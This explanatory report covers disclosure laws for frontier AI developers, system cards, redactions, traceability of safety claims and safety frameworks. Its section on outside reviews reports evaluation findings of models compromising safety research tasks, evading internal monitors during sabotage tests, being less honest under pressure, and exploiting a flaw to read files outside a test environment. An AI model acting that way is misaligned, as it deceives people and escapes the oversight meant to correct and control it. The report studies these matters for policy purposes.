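# Reporting requirements for AI developers: disclosures on compliance, risk and societal impact, and how far they can be traced

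## What AI developers must report, and what it means to trace a report

Laws and voluntary commitments call on AI developers to disclose how they test their models, what dangers they find and what goes wrong after release. The heaviest duties apply to frontier developers, companies that train models using more computing power than a threshold set in law. Most of the binding rules are recent. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. The European Union began enforcing the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models in August 2026, and New York and Illinois have passed laws similar to California's that apply from January 1, 2027.

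Developers produce four kinds of report under these rules. A release report accompanies a new model and describes its intended uses, the risks its developer assessed and the results of those assessments. A standing framework, or safety framework, is the developer's general policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. A periodic filing goes to a regulator on a schedule, whether or not a new model has come out. Developers send an incident report to an authority when something has gone seriously wrong with a model.

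Developers call the release report a system card or model card. The state laws require a "transparency report" but accept a system card that contains the same information. The European version, under the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, is the "Model Report," which covers models that may pose systemic risk, the EU's term for a risk of large-scale harm. Companies that have signed that part of the Code send the report to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises providers of general-purpose models.

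### Why governments chose disclosure

California turned to disclosure after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a frontier AI bill that covered models costing over $100 million to train, in September 2024. Newsom asked three academic and policy leaders to advise the state on what to do instead. The next summer, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) proposed an approach they called "trust but verify" in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. Within months, lawmakers took up the approach in SB 53, the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), and credited the report in the bill's opening findings.

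The case for disclosure rests on the fact that AI developers know more about their models than legislators do. Developers train the models, run the tests and see the early failures, while legislators see only the product and what the company says about it. Bommasani and colleagues compare this with the oil industry, where ExxonMobil's own researchers modeled future warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company told the public that such projections were speculative. They argue that this kind of information gap opens whenever the people who study a technology's harms also sell it, though they do not accuse AI companies of the same conduct. They also found the AI industry opaque in the most important areas. On a 2024 index of major developers, the average score was 34% for openness about training data, 31% for risk mitigations and 15% for the effects of models once in use.

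A second reason to require disclosure is timing. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as its lead writer, describes an "evidence dilemma." Writing rules too early may lock in policies that do not work, but waiting too long may leave people exposed to serious harm. Disclosure requirements oblige companies to hand over evidence now, which lawmakers can use to decide whether they need technical rules later.

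The "trust" half of SB 53 relies on a document in which a large frontier developer sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and its own procedures for handling them. The developer must publish the document and comply with it, so breaking its own policy violates state law. The statute also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time.

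The laws provide less for verification than for disclosure. Bommasani and colleagues wanted independent evaluators and protected whistleblowers to check what companies say, and they describe transparency as a means to accountability that is often insufficient alone. SB 53 protects certain employees who report dangers, but it does not require anyone outside the company to examine its claims. Of the three state laws, only Illinois's requires an outside audit, starting in 2028.

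Some critics object that disclosure may expose trade secrets or security flaws, slow companies down, or amount to compelled speech under the First Amendment. Bommasani and colleagues reply that companies already produce most of this information for internal use, and that US courts are more likely to uphold a mandate when the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial" and the burden is light. Other critics call disclosure "transparency washing," a show of openness that changes nothing. The reply to them is that governments should make reports public and decide beforehand how they will analyze and act on them. It is easy to require publication by statute, but planning how to use the reports depends on the agency that receives them, and no state has much of a record of doing so yet.

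The major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, but the California Legislature made reporting compulsory because, it said, "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient."

### The main regimes

Seven sets of rules and commitments account for most of what developers now report. The three state laws share much of their wording. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. An amendment signed in March 2026 brought it closer to California's SB 53, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the third such state law according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

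| Regime | Legal status | Who is covered | Who receives the reports | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Act binding; Code voluntary | Providers of general-purpose AI models, with extra duties for models that may pose systemic risk | AI Office, national authorities and firms that build on the model; the public, for a summary of training content | AI Office enforcement from August 2, 2026 |
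| California SB 53 | Binding | Frontier developers, with extra duties for large ones | The public; California Office of Emergency Services | January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Binding | As in California, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | The public; a new office in the Department of Financial Services | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Binding | As in California, for models developed, deployed or operating in Illinois | The public; the state emergency management agency; the Attorney General | January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties from January 1, 2028 |
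| White House commitments | Voluntary | Companies that agreed to them | The public | 2023 |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Seoul summit) | Voluntary | Companies that agreed to them | The public; more detail for trusted parties, including home governments | 2024 |
| G7 commitments | Voluntary | Companies that agreed to them | The public | 2023 |

The dates for the state laws come from the comparison in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), and the European date comes from the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission's notice also mentions a code on labeling deepfakes and other AI-generated content. More than 180 organizations have signed that code, but it is unrelated to Model Reports.

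At the federal level, President Trump signed an order on June 2, 2026 that lets developers voluntarily give the government early access to "covered frontier models," up to 30 days before wider release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). The order gave agencies until August 1 to design the scheme, according to Rubin, Gass and colleagues' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). Early access lets officials examine a model, but it is not a written report that someone can check later. Federal rules could still displace part of the state system, because all three state laws let a developer meet the incident-reporting duty by following a federal standard that the state has recognized as equivalent or stricter.

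### Which developers the thresholds catch

Both the EU and the states measure a model's size by the number of operations used to train it. An operation is one arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. Bommasani and colleagues give this figure as of March 2025. The state laws start at 10²⁶, ten times higher. If 10,000 chips each performed 10¹⁵ operations a second without pause, they would pass the EU threshold in about eleven and a half days and the state threshold in about 116.

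State law counts the computing operations used in fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications as well as in the initial training run, so a model that finishes initial training at 9 × 10²⁵ operations becomes a frontier model if later training adds another 2 × 10²⁵. A company also becomes a frontier developer as soon as it begins a training run that it intends to exceed the threshold.

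SB 53 then separates frontier developers by revenue. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. A startup with $200 million in revenue that trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations must publish a short transparency report, with items such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. It must also report critical safety incidents, as the statute defines them. It does not have to publish a safety framework or say anything about catastrophic risk, and the statute's civil penalty applies only to large frontier developers. A company with $600 million in revenue that trained the same model would have the full set of obligations.

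Bommasani and colleagues had warned against sorting developers by company size, since small firms, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, can build influential and possibly risky models. In its findings, the Legislature conceded that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risk in the future, but it left that risk to later legislation to avoid burdening firms behind the frontier. That choice is defensible, but it means that the absence of a risk assessment may reflect a company's finances rather than the risk its model poses.

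Training computation is an imperfect measure too. Developers can estimate it before training starts, so they know early which rules will apply. But algorithms improve, and if a model needs 10²⁶ operations to train one year, an equally capable one may need far fewer the next. The measure also leaves out how many people use the model and how much computation it uses to answer questions, which developers increasingly rely on to get better results. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that a computing threshold works best as a first filter, followed by other measures. The EU's rules are closer to that advice. Regulators there may also consider capability tests, the size of the training data or a reach of at least 10,000 registered business users, and a scientific panel can raise an alert about a model below the threshold. The state definitions have no such alternative route. California's Department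 of Technology must instead recommend updates every year, with the first due by January 1, 2027.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company is covered, because a finished model does not reveal how much computation went into training it. Bommasani and colleagues point to an earlier AI policy in New York that let companies judge for themselves whether the rule applied to them, which was followed by widespread "null compliance". The RAISE Act partly addresses this problem by requiring large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement with the state. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the supervising office must publish a list of those that have filed. A company's absence from the list would give a journalist or competitor a reason to ask why, though it would not prove that the company is breaking the law.

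### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Most of what the state laws require large developers to disclose concerns "catastrophic risk," and the term has a narrower meaning than it does in ordinary speech. The risk must be foreseeable and material. It must be a risk that the developer's work on a frontier model, or the model's storage, use or deployment, will materially contribute to one of two outcomes: more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or property losses and damage above $1 billion. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage. The harm must also arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

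- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack or, had a human done it, would be murder, assault, extortion or theft;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risk from information publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, from lawful activity of the federal government, and from harm that a model caused together with other software, if the model did not contribute materially. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats the definition almost word for word, and Latham & Watkins describes the Illinois version as consistent with both.

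The definition covers only harm from a "single incident", so a model that helped thousands of unconnected swindlers steal modest sums could cause more than $1 billion in losses and still fall outside it. Discrimination in hiring would also fall outside it, as would psychological harm that builds up over months of conversation. The second item on the list applies only when no human is supervising the conduct, so it would seem not to apply if a criminal group directs a model through every stage of an attack on a power grid. The first item has no such condition, and it covers a terrorist who gets expert help with a pathogen however closely he supervises the model.

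European law covers a wider range of risks. The Commission's list of systemic risks includes weapons, loss of control and cyber offence, but also harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. A developer that sells the same model in the EU and the United States may therefore have to assess manipulation under European law, while lawfully omitting it from its American transparency report.

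### The four links of a traceable statement

Bommasani and colleagues ask for information that is "available, shareable, legible, and verifiable." Traceability is a practical test of whether information is verifiable. A statement in a report is traceable when a reader can follow it to the rule it addresses, the evidence behind it, the model version it concerns and the action that followed.

Suppose the system card for an invented model, Alder 2, contains this sentence: "We tested Alder 2 for biological-weapons risk, found it below our threshold for concern, and strengthened our safeguards before release." How far can a reader trace these claims?

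Finding the rule requires checking both SB 53 and the developer's own framework. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, but only the framework under which it makes those assessments defines the threshold. The sentence identifies neither the framework's version nor the threshold. A developer may revise its framework at any time, provided it publishes any material change and a justification within 30 days, so the meaning of "our threshold" could change between March and June. System cards also mix required and voluntary disclosures, and SB 53 does not require the developer to distinguish them.

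The evidence is harder to obtain. "Tested" might refer to a multiple-choice quiz or to a trial in which novices tried laboratory work with the model's help, and these support very different conclusions. The law requires only summaries. Developers may also redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as they describe and justify the redactions where they can.

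It may also be unclear which version of a model a report describes, because the name "Alder 2" can stay the same while the model changes. The developer may have tested an intermediate version and continued training for another month before release, or may have updated the model since. SB 53 requires a new transparency report for a "substantially modified version" but leaves each large developer to explain, in its framework, how it decides what is substantial. Two companies could therefore make the same update and only one of them publish a new report.

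The sentence mentions that the developer strengthened its safeguards, but omits which ones and why a model below the threshold needed them. The test result may have worried someone, or the company may have planned the change anyway, in which case it was unrelated to the test.

A traceable version might read: "Section 4 of our safety framework (version 3) requires a score below 60% on our 200-question virology test. The released model, build 2.0.7, scored 48%. Because this exceeds our 45% warning level, we added a filter for virology requests on May 4, the day of release." A reader may still think that the 60% limit is wrong or that the test is too easy, and can now make that objection precisely. A traceable claim can still be false, but people other than the developer can find where it might be wrong.

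None of the three state laws requires all of this, but Illinois comes closest with one provision. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as it left the state Senate, requires large developers to provide their risk summaries in machine-readable form "to facilitate verification of model claims." Latham & Watkins list the same requirement in the signed law. Machine-readable summaries would make it easier to compare many models at once, but they would still lack any build number that the developer had left out.

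### Public reports and confidential ones

How far a reader can trace a statement also depends on who the reader is. Under the state laws, developers publish frameworks and transparency reports on their websites. They send incident reports and periodic summaries of risk from their own use of their models to a state agency, and all three states exempt these from public records requests. California also tells its Office of Emergency Services to restrict the summaries to staff with a specific need to know.

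Under European law, more of the reported information goes to officials. According to the Commission, providers of general-purpose models must document certain information for authorities or for companies that build on the model, and must give the public a summary of the training content. A frontier developer can therefore end up describing one model's dangers twice, in a public system card and in a Model Report for the AI Office. Few people outside the company and the Office could compare the two.

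Bommasani and colleagues generally favor publication, arguing that citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to notice technological harms and that governments have limited staff to look for them. They make exceptions for details of specific vulnerabilities, which should go first to the people who can fix them, and for commercially sensitive facts, which companies can give to a government that keeps them secure. The California Legislature justified its own exemption by saying that publishing incident reports and internal-use assessments could endanger people or hamper those dealing with an incident.

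These are good reasons to redact a report, but the public cannot follow the evidence link past a redaction. The developer of Alder 2, for example, would be right to withhold its virology questions, which might help someone cause harm. SB 53 requires the developer to keep the unredacted text for five years but does not specify who may ask to see it. It also requires the Office of Emergency Services to review the incident reports that developers file, but not their internal-use summaries.

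The confidential channels will give the public only an annual digest of critical safety incidents, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Each state must anonymize and aggregate the information first. Readers can then learn roughly how many incidents an agency reviewed, and probably what kind they were, but not which model was involved in an incident or what its developer did next.

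## Reports issued when a model is released

Most of what the public can learn about a new frontier model's dangers comes from the report its developer publishes at release. Developers wrote these reports for years before any law required them. They started with short model cards and now publish system cards that can run past 200 pages.

### From model cards to system cards

According to *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), researchers proposed the model card in 2018 as a standard document to accompany a machine-learning model. A full card describes the model, its intended uses and its training data, gives performance metrics, and discusses ethical considerations and caveats. Hugging Face, a website where developers share downloadable models, adopted a template for model cards.

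Developers left much of the template blank. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) found that, in a sample of 378 Hugging Face cards, more than half described the model, its training data and its intended use. Only 6.9% had a section on metrics, and almost none covered ethical considerations or caveats. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang et al., 2024) analyzed 32,111 cards and found that developers filled in the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation among the least often. When cards in the top 1,000 did have a limitations section, it averaged 161 words, one of the highest figures for any section.

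The numbers are a poor guide to what frontier developers publish today, because anyone can upload a model to Hugging Face and no regulator required these documents. They do show how people treat an optional template.

The template itself was also incomplete. *Model Cards Revisited* (2025) compares model cards with published ethical guidelines for AI. Cards commonly explained what a model can do and included code examples, but none described how the model arrives at its predictions or discussed trade-offs such as accuracy against fairness. Neither the cards nor the frameworks developers were following covered the information needed to reproduce the model's development.

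A model card describes a model on its own, but the risks also depend on the product around it. A model that can only write text in a chatbot might delete a company's files once someone connects it to a command line. *Blueprints of Trust* credits Meta with formalizing the system card, under the name "System-Level Transparency," to cover the data, the model and the product together. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, have identical weights, the numbers a model learns in training, but Fable has extra safeguards that block some work in biology and cybersecurity. A document about the weights alone could not show which requests each product would refuse.

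### California's eleven items, and one card that answers them

California's SB 53 sets the minimum contents of a transparency report but not its format. It requires seven items from every frontier developer and four more from large ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, is convenient to check against these requirements because Anthropic names the law in it.

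| Item in SB 53 | Who must report it | Anthropic's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's website | Every frontier developer | Address on the cover |
| Way for a person to contact the developer | Every frontier developer | Link to a support page |
| Release date | Every frontier developer | Date on the cover |
| Supported languages | Every frontier developer | "Multilingual," with quality that varies by language |
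| Types of output | Every frontier developer | Text only |
| Intended uses | Every frontier developer | General use for Fable; use by vetted people and organizations for Mythos |
| General restrictions on use | Every frontier developer | Link to a usage policy; extra safeguards on Fable |
| Summary of catastrophic risk assessments | Large developers | Tests for chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, and misaligned behavior, among others |
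| Summary of the results | Large developers | A judgment for each of these risks, with detailed scores |
| Extent of outside evaluators' involvement | Large developers | Most tests run in-house; outside testers named for some |
| Other steps taken under the safety framework | Large developers | Safeguards chosen for the release; link to the framework |

The answers to the basic items vary in precision. "Text only" is exact, but a Swahili speaker could not tell from "multilingual" whether Anthropic supports Swahili. A later chapter does report scores on two multilingual tests. "General use" excludes almost nothing. The restrictions are in a linked policy, which Anthropic can revise without changing the card.

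Anthropic is much more specific about biological risk. Its framework sets a lower threshold, CB-1, for a model that could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, and a higher one, CB-2, for a model that could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Fable 5.1 had passed CB-1 but not CB-2, and released it with the same biological safeguards as its predecessor. The tests behind the judgment have their own chapter, so a reader can follow the claim from the threshold to the evidence and the safeguards.

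It is also fairly clear which version of the model each result comes from. Developers save many snapshots of a model during training, and Anthropic states that it tested the final snapshots unless it notes otherwise. It also labels whether results come from Fable, Mythos, or a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards.

Even when the reporting is good, interpreting a result can take considerable judgment. In a test of whether the model could run an online influence campaign, the helpful-only version scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test used simulated people and appeared to be saturated, meaning that it was so easy that it no longer distinguished between strong models. Those are reasonable grounds for distrusting the test and for building a harder one. Anthropic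 disclosed enough for readers to question its classification, and a critic could say that a developer should act on a worrying score until it has a better test.

The biological judgment has a similar weakness. In its November card for the next version, Mythos 5.2, Anthropic described an exercise in which teams used the model to work on bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, but no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the card, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that the model fell short of CB-2 but asked what higher number would have crossed the threshold. Without an answer, an outsider can check the scores but not whether they justify the conclusion.

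It is hard to tell which parts of the card the law requires, because the contents list follows Anthropic's own categories. About 31 pages cover assessments under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's original safety framework, while about 40 cover capabilities and 27 cover model welfare, which SB 53 does not mention. Anthropic says that a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, formalizes how it meets SB 53 and the EU Code. Someone tracing a test result to a legal duty may need to read both policies as well as the card.

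OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which came out two days later, shows more clearly how a rule led to action in cybersecurity. It reports that the model reached the "Critical" level in the company's Preparedness Framework. Given suitable tools, the model can discover and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-defended systems without step-by-step human direction. The framework requires safeguards for such a model even inside the company. OpenAI encrypted saved copies of the model, monitored all work in which it used tools, and paused internal workloads that did not comply. But the card gives no dates for these steps, so an outsider cannot tell how long the model ran before they were in place.

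Layout can also make a claim easier to trace. In the Astra card, OpenAI put its framework assessment in chapter 10, starting on page 71. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, puts the assessment near the front. Separate headings distinguish the tests that OpenAI used to judge each threshold from "additional informational assessments," so readers can quickly see which scores counted toward the decision.

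SB 53 does not require this much detail. It calls only for summaries, so a large developer could comply with a far shorter document, although the Legislature encouraged developers to match or exceed industry best practice. The law does not require developers to report the computing power used in training, the energy consumed or the exact build they tested.

### When the California report is due

Under SB 53, a developer must publish its transparency report no later than the day it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Under the law's definition, a developer deploys a model when it lets third parties use it, modify it, copy it or build it into other software. This excludes use by the developer's own staff and access given to outsiders mainly to develop or evaluate the model. A company can therefore use a model internally for months before it must publish the report.

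The law allows no grace period after the model is released. If a large developer fails to publish a compliant report, only California's Attorney General can sue, for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

Suppose a developer lets 50 outside researchers test a model in March, opens it to paying customers on May 1 and publishes its report on May 10. The March access would not require a report if its main purpose was evaluation. The May release would, so the report would be nine days late, and customers would have gone without the risk summary until then. Calling the May release a "preview" would not change this, because the statute's definition depends on whether third parties can use the model and why they have access.

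### The European Documentation Form and Model Report

The EU Code divides information about a newly released model between two documents, and the public has no general right to read either in full. The Code exempts some open-source models from the more basic document. Soder and Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, counted about 33 models above the computing threshold for the Code's systemic-risk duties by July 2025. They expect that companies documenting their models differently from the Code might face closer scrutiny from regulators.

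The basic document is the Model Documentation Form. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), it covers:

- the model's name, version, release date and license;
- its architecture, size, and input and output formats;
- its intended uses and the software or hardware it needs;
- how the provider trained it and why it chose that design;
- the source, type, volume and curation of the training data;
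- the computing power and energy used to train and run it.

Providers must complete the form before they put the model on the European market, keep it up to date and store it for at least ten years. They release it on request. A company that builds on the model should receive the information it needs within 14 days, unless there is a legitimate reason for delay, and the AI Office sets its own deadlines. The Code encourages providers to publish the form but does not require them to. The form would provide several details missing from a California transparency report, such as the model's version number, but mainly to officials and business customers.

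The Model Report is closer to a system card, with more of the underlying evidence. In it, the provider must explain why it considers the model's systemic risks acceptable, what safety margin it allowed, and which foreseeable circumstances would undermine that reasoning. A provider might write that its model's cybersecurity risk is acceptable as long as the model cannot complete a certain kind of attack unaided. If a later test showed that it could, the justification would no longer hold by the provider's own account. SB 53 has no comparable requirement.

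The Model Report must also include five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. A score alone doesn't show why a model failed. If a model answers only 48% of virology questions correctly, it may lack the knowledge, or it may be able to answer correctly but refuse. In the second case, someone who got around the refusals could get much more help than the score suggests. Five samples might be enough to reveal the refusals, and random selection makes it harder for the provider to show only flattering samples.

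Providers must link to outside evaluators' reports or explain why they did not use one. They also describe the development methods and safeguards they plan to use over the next six months, and how they expect future models to differ. A company would have good reason to keep those expected differences from its competitors.

Providers should send the report to the AI Office by the time the model reaches the market, with no redactions except those that national security law requires. A provider acting in good faith can get 15 more days if it promptly sends an interim report with its reasons for going ahead. For the most capable models, providers must update the report at least every six months, unless the model has not materially changed or they are about to release a better one. Models released before August 2, 2025 may still lack a report, because providers have until August 2, 2027 to bring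 them into compliance with the AI Act.

Providers have to publish only a summary of the Model Report, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The summary must describe the results and safeguards at a high level. Providers do not have to publish one for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a model whose risks they have already assessed as acceptable. To qualify, the new model must perform no better than the older one on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not raise the risk, and must have no known differences that would make it more dangerous. This exemption reduces paperwork for smaller models, but the public may be unable to check the comparison.

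### What outside reviews of frontier system cards have found

A card can cover every required subject and still contain results that nobody else can confirm. Researchers at the Norwegian institute Simula compared Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the versions before those discussed above, with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results because they depended on Anthropic's internal testing software, very large computing budgets or settings that customers could not use. The researchers found similar practices at the other companies.

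The researchers also objected that Anthropic disclosed bad news beneath a headline they considered reassuring. In tests that Anthropic included in the card, the UK AI Security Institute found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Anthropic also disclosed that the model had become worse at handling conversations about self-harm and at resisting prompt injection, an attack that hides malicious instructions in material the model reads. The researchers saw comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

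The September cards do better on this point, at least in their opening pages. One of the main safety points OpenAI lists for the launch is that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI adds that Astra could sometimes evade internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. Anthropic writes in its executive summary that Mythos 5.1 is "less honest under pressure" than recent Claude models. It also reports that the model exploited a flaw during outside testing to read files beyond its test environment, which Anthropic rated a low-severity incident. A busy reader would see these results without searching a 200-page document.

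Simula's researchers credited Anthropic with disclosing more than its competitors about contamination, which occurs when a model has seen test questions during training and its scores overstate its ability. But they found that Anthropic had stopped giving certain details about contaminated data. It had also added a background safeguard that lowered the model's performance on some advanced tasks without explicitly telling users. This affects traceability because an outsider repeating a test through the public product might unknowingly test a weaker system than the one described in the card.

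These reviews depend on a few people closely reading very long documents, so automated scoring could cover more models. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) describes software that gathers a model's documentation from scattered public sources and scores its completeness by agreement among several language models. It uses only public information, on the grounds that outsiders cannot check what a company would share on request. The method can find topics missing from the documentation of hundreds of models, but a high completeness score does not show that the statements are true.

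Disclosures about a model are harder to trace when they are scattered across several documents. To follow everything in the summary of the Fable 5.1 card, a reader would need Anthropic's safety policies, its August 2026 Risk Report, its usage policy and its framework for rating jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards. *ES-Trace* (2026), a study of how developers document code-writing models, points out that earlier research mostly examined single documents and did not trace evidence between related ones. A topic that a card covers briefly may be covered fully in another document, and a linked page may not support the claim it is cited for.

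### Corrections after release

System cards also change after publication. OpenAI published the Astra card on September 3 and had added six entries to its change log by September 29. It corrected the model's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, because it had configured the earlier run incorrectly. OpenAI also removed a comparison chart, saying this was to reduce confusion. Later updates added appendices on two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and on "dots," a set of always-on agents that run on Astra. SB 53 does not mention new products that run on an existing model, so the appendix on dots may well go beyond what the law requires.

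A small correction by Anthropic shows why these logs are useful. The executive summary of its card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 originally described the risk from misaligned behavior as "low," although the chapter it summarized had "very low." On June 25, 2026, Anthropic (2026) changed the summary to match the chapter. In the September card, Anthropic raised the rating for the new model from "very low" to "low," citing recent incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations. A reader comparing that card with the uncorrected June summary would see "low" in both and conclude that the rating had not changed.

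The same June update corrected the description of how one benchmark, BenchCAD, was graded. Anthropic had described a grading change that it had not yet made when it ran the tests behind the published scores. A researcher who followed that description to reproduce the results would have used the wrong grading method and might have attributed the difference in scores to the model.

OpenAI warns that the scores it gives for earlier models in comparisons may come from later versions of those models, and may differ from those it published when the models were first released. Two cards can therefore both be correct even if they give different scores for what appears to be the same model on the same test.

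SB 53 does not require developers to log corrections to a transparency report, but the EU Code requires providers to log updates to a Model Report, stating what they changed and why, with a date and a new version number. Providers send that log to the AI Office rather than publishing it, so OpenAI and Anthropic could stop publishing their change logs, useful as they are.

### Training data

SB 53 has no training data requirement because another California law, Assembly Bill 2013, already covered the subject. That law requires developers to post documentation of a generative AI system's training data on their websites before making the system, or a substantial modification of it, available to Californians. For systems already released since January 1, 2022, the deadline was January 1, 2026. The law applies to generative AI systems in general, so it covers many developers below SB 53's computing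 threshold. Rishi Bommasani, a lead author of the report that shaped SB 53, told CalMatters that he hoped the data law would provide transparency that SB 53 does not.

The system cards contain little information about training data. Anthropic describes the training data for Fable 5.1 as "a proprietary mix" of public internet content, public and private datasets, and synthetic data generated by other models. OpenAI writes that it trained Astra on "diverse datasets" and filtered them, in part to reduce personal information. Neither description would help a novelist find out whether a company had used her books, or a scientist judge whether a model had been trained on papers about dangerous pathogens. The training sections also tend to stay the same from one release to the next. Mowshowitz found no meaningful differences between the training section of the Fable 5.2 card and those in earlier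 cards.

Outsiders can test one claim in Anthropic's description, that its web crawler follows robots.txt, a file in which website owners specify what automated programs may visit. Anthropic calls the crawler, which collects pages for training, ClaudeBot, and says it does not enter pages behind a password. A newspaper could block ClaudeBot in its robots.txt file and then check its own server records for visits. The result would be evidence from outside the company, though it would not show what Anthropic obtained from other datasets. OpenAI's shorter description contains no similar claim that outsiders could check.

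These details overlap with the copyright chapter of the EU Code. Signatories promise to respect robots.txt, not to bypass paywalls and other technical barriers, and to give rights holders a contact for complaints. The Code encourages them to publish a summary of their copyright policy. European law also requires a public summary of training content, but the fuller account of sources, volume and curation is in the Documentation Form, which officials and business customers can see only on request.

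Developers can be just as general about the people who help train their models. Anthropic pays workers through outside platforms to compare answers and test the model's safety. In the Fable 5.1 card, it commits to using only platforms that share its belief in "fair and ethical compensation," and refers to standards in its procurement contracts. The card's section on these workers doesn't give a pay rate or name a platform, and a reader would need at least one of these to check the commitment.

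### What companies may leave out

The strongest reason for redaction is to protect safeguards. Many developers use classifiers, separate programs that scan requests and answers for dangerous content. Publishing exactly which requests a classifier misses would show people how to get past it. The EU Code therefore requires signatories to remove from public summaries any information that would make their safety or security measures less effective.

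A developer that keeps its test questions private, on virology for example, will also get more reliable results when it reuses them on later models. Questions and answers that appear online can end up in the next model's training data, and that model may then score well without being more capable. However, other researchers cannot check the quality of questions that are kept private.

Trade-secret claims are harder to assess from outside. A training method may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and a rival could copy it from a sufficiently detailed report. A stricter rule might also lead the company to write less down. But only the company knows how valuable the secret is, and it benefits from defining trade secrets broadly. CalMatters describes trade-secret claims as a common way for companies to avoid sharing information about their models.

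Developers can reveal some details without giving competitors much help. Anthropic's September card has an appendix with the questions from its model welfare interviews and another with the blocklist it used for Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test of academic knowledge. The blocklist presumably keeps the model, which can search the web during the test, away from pages that contain the answers. Publishing it lets another laboratory run the test under the same conditions.

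An unredacted document can also rely on a redacted one to explain its claims. When Anthropic raised its alignment risk rating in September, it referred readers to its August 2026 Risk Report for the explanation, and the linked copy of that report is redacted. The public can see the new rating and a short reason for it, but cannot be sure of seeing all the reasoning.

Omissions are harder to detect than redactions, which leave a visible gap for the developer to justify. Because the law requires only a summary of each risk assessment, a developer can leave out a weak result or an awkward detail about its methods without having to redact or justify anything. The ban on materially misleading statements limits what can be left out, but someone would have to know about the missing result to invoke it. In Europe, the AI Office can compare the public summary with the full Model Report. California's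 law does not require developers to send the state an unredacted copy of the transparency report or the assessments behind it, so an official there would usually start with the same document as everyone else.

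## Safety frameworks and how developers report changes to them

A system card may report that a model is below a threshold, but the developer sets that threshold in its own safety framework. Developers revise these frameworks often. Anthropic has published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026. SB 53 makes the framework binding on large developers, so when one of these developers loosens a commitment, it also narrows what counts as a violation.

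### Thresholds, tests and safeguards

Most frameworks are based on if-then commitments. The developer names a dangerous capability, sets a threshold for it, chooses tests, and says which safeguards it will use if a model reaches the threshold. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, if a model reaches the "High" threshold, the company must sufficiently reduce the risks before deploying it. If a model reaches "Critical," as Astra did, the company must start using safeguards during development.

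OpenAI's posts about Astra show the sequence. On August 7, 2026, after tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capabilities. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company added its monitoring requirement once it reached that conclusion, and many research workloads were still paused on August 18. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on September 1 in *Path to Astra*. The posts give some of the dates missing from the system card, but not when each safeguard was in place.

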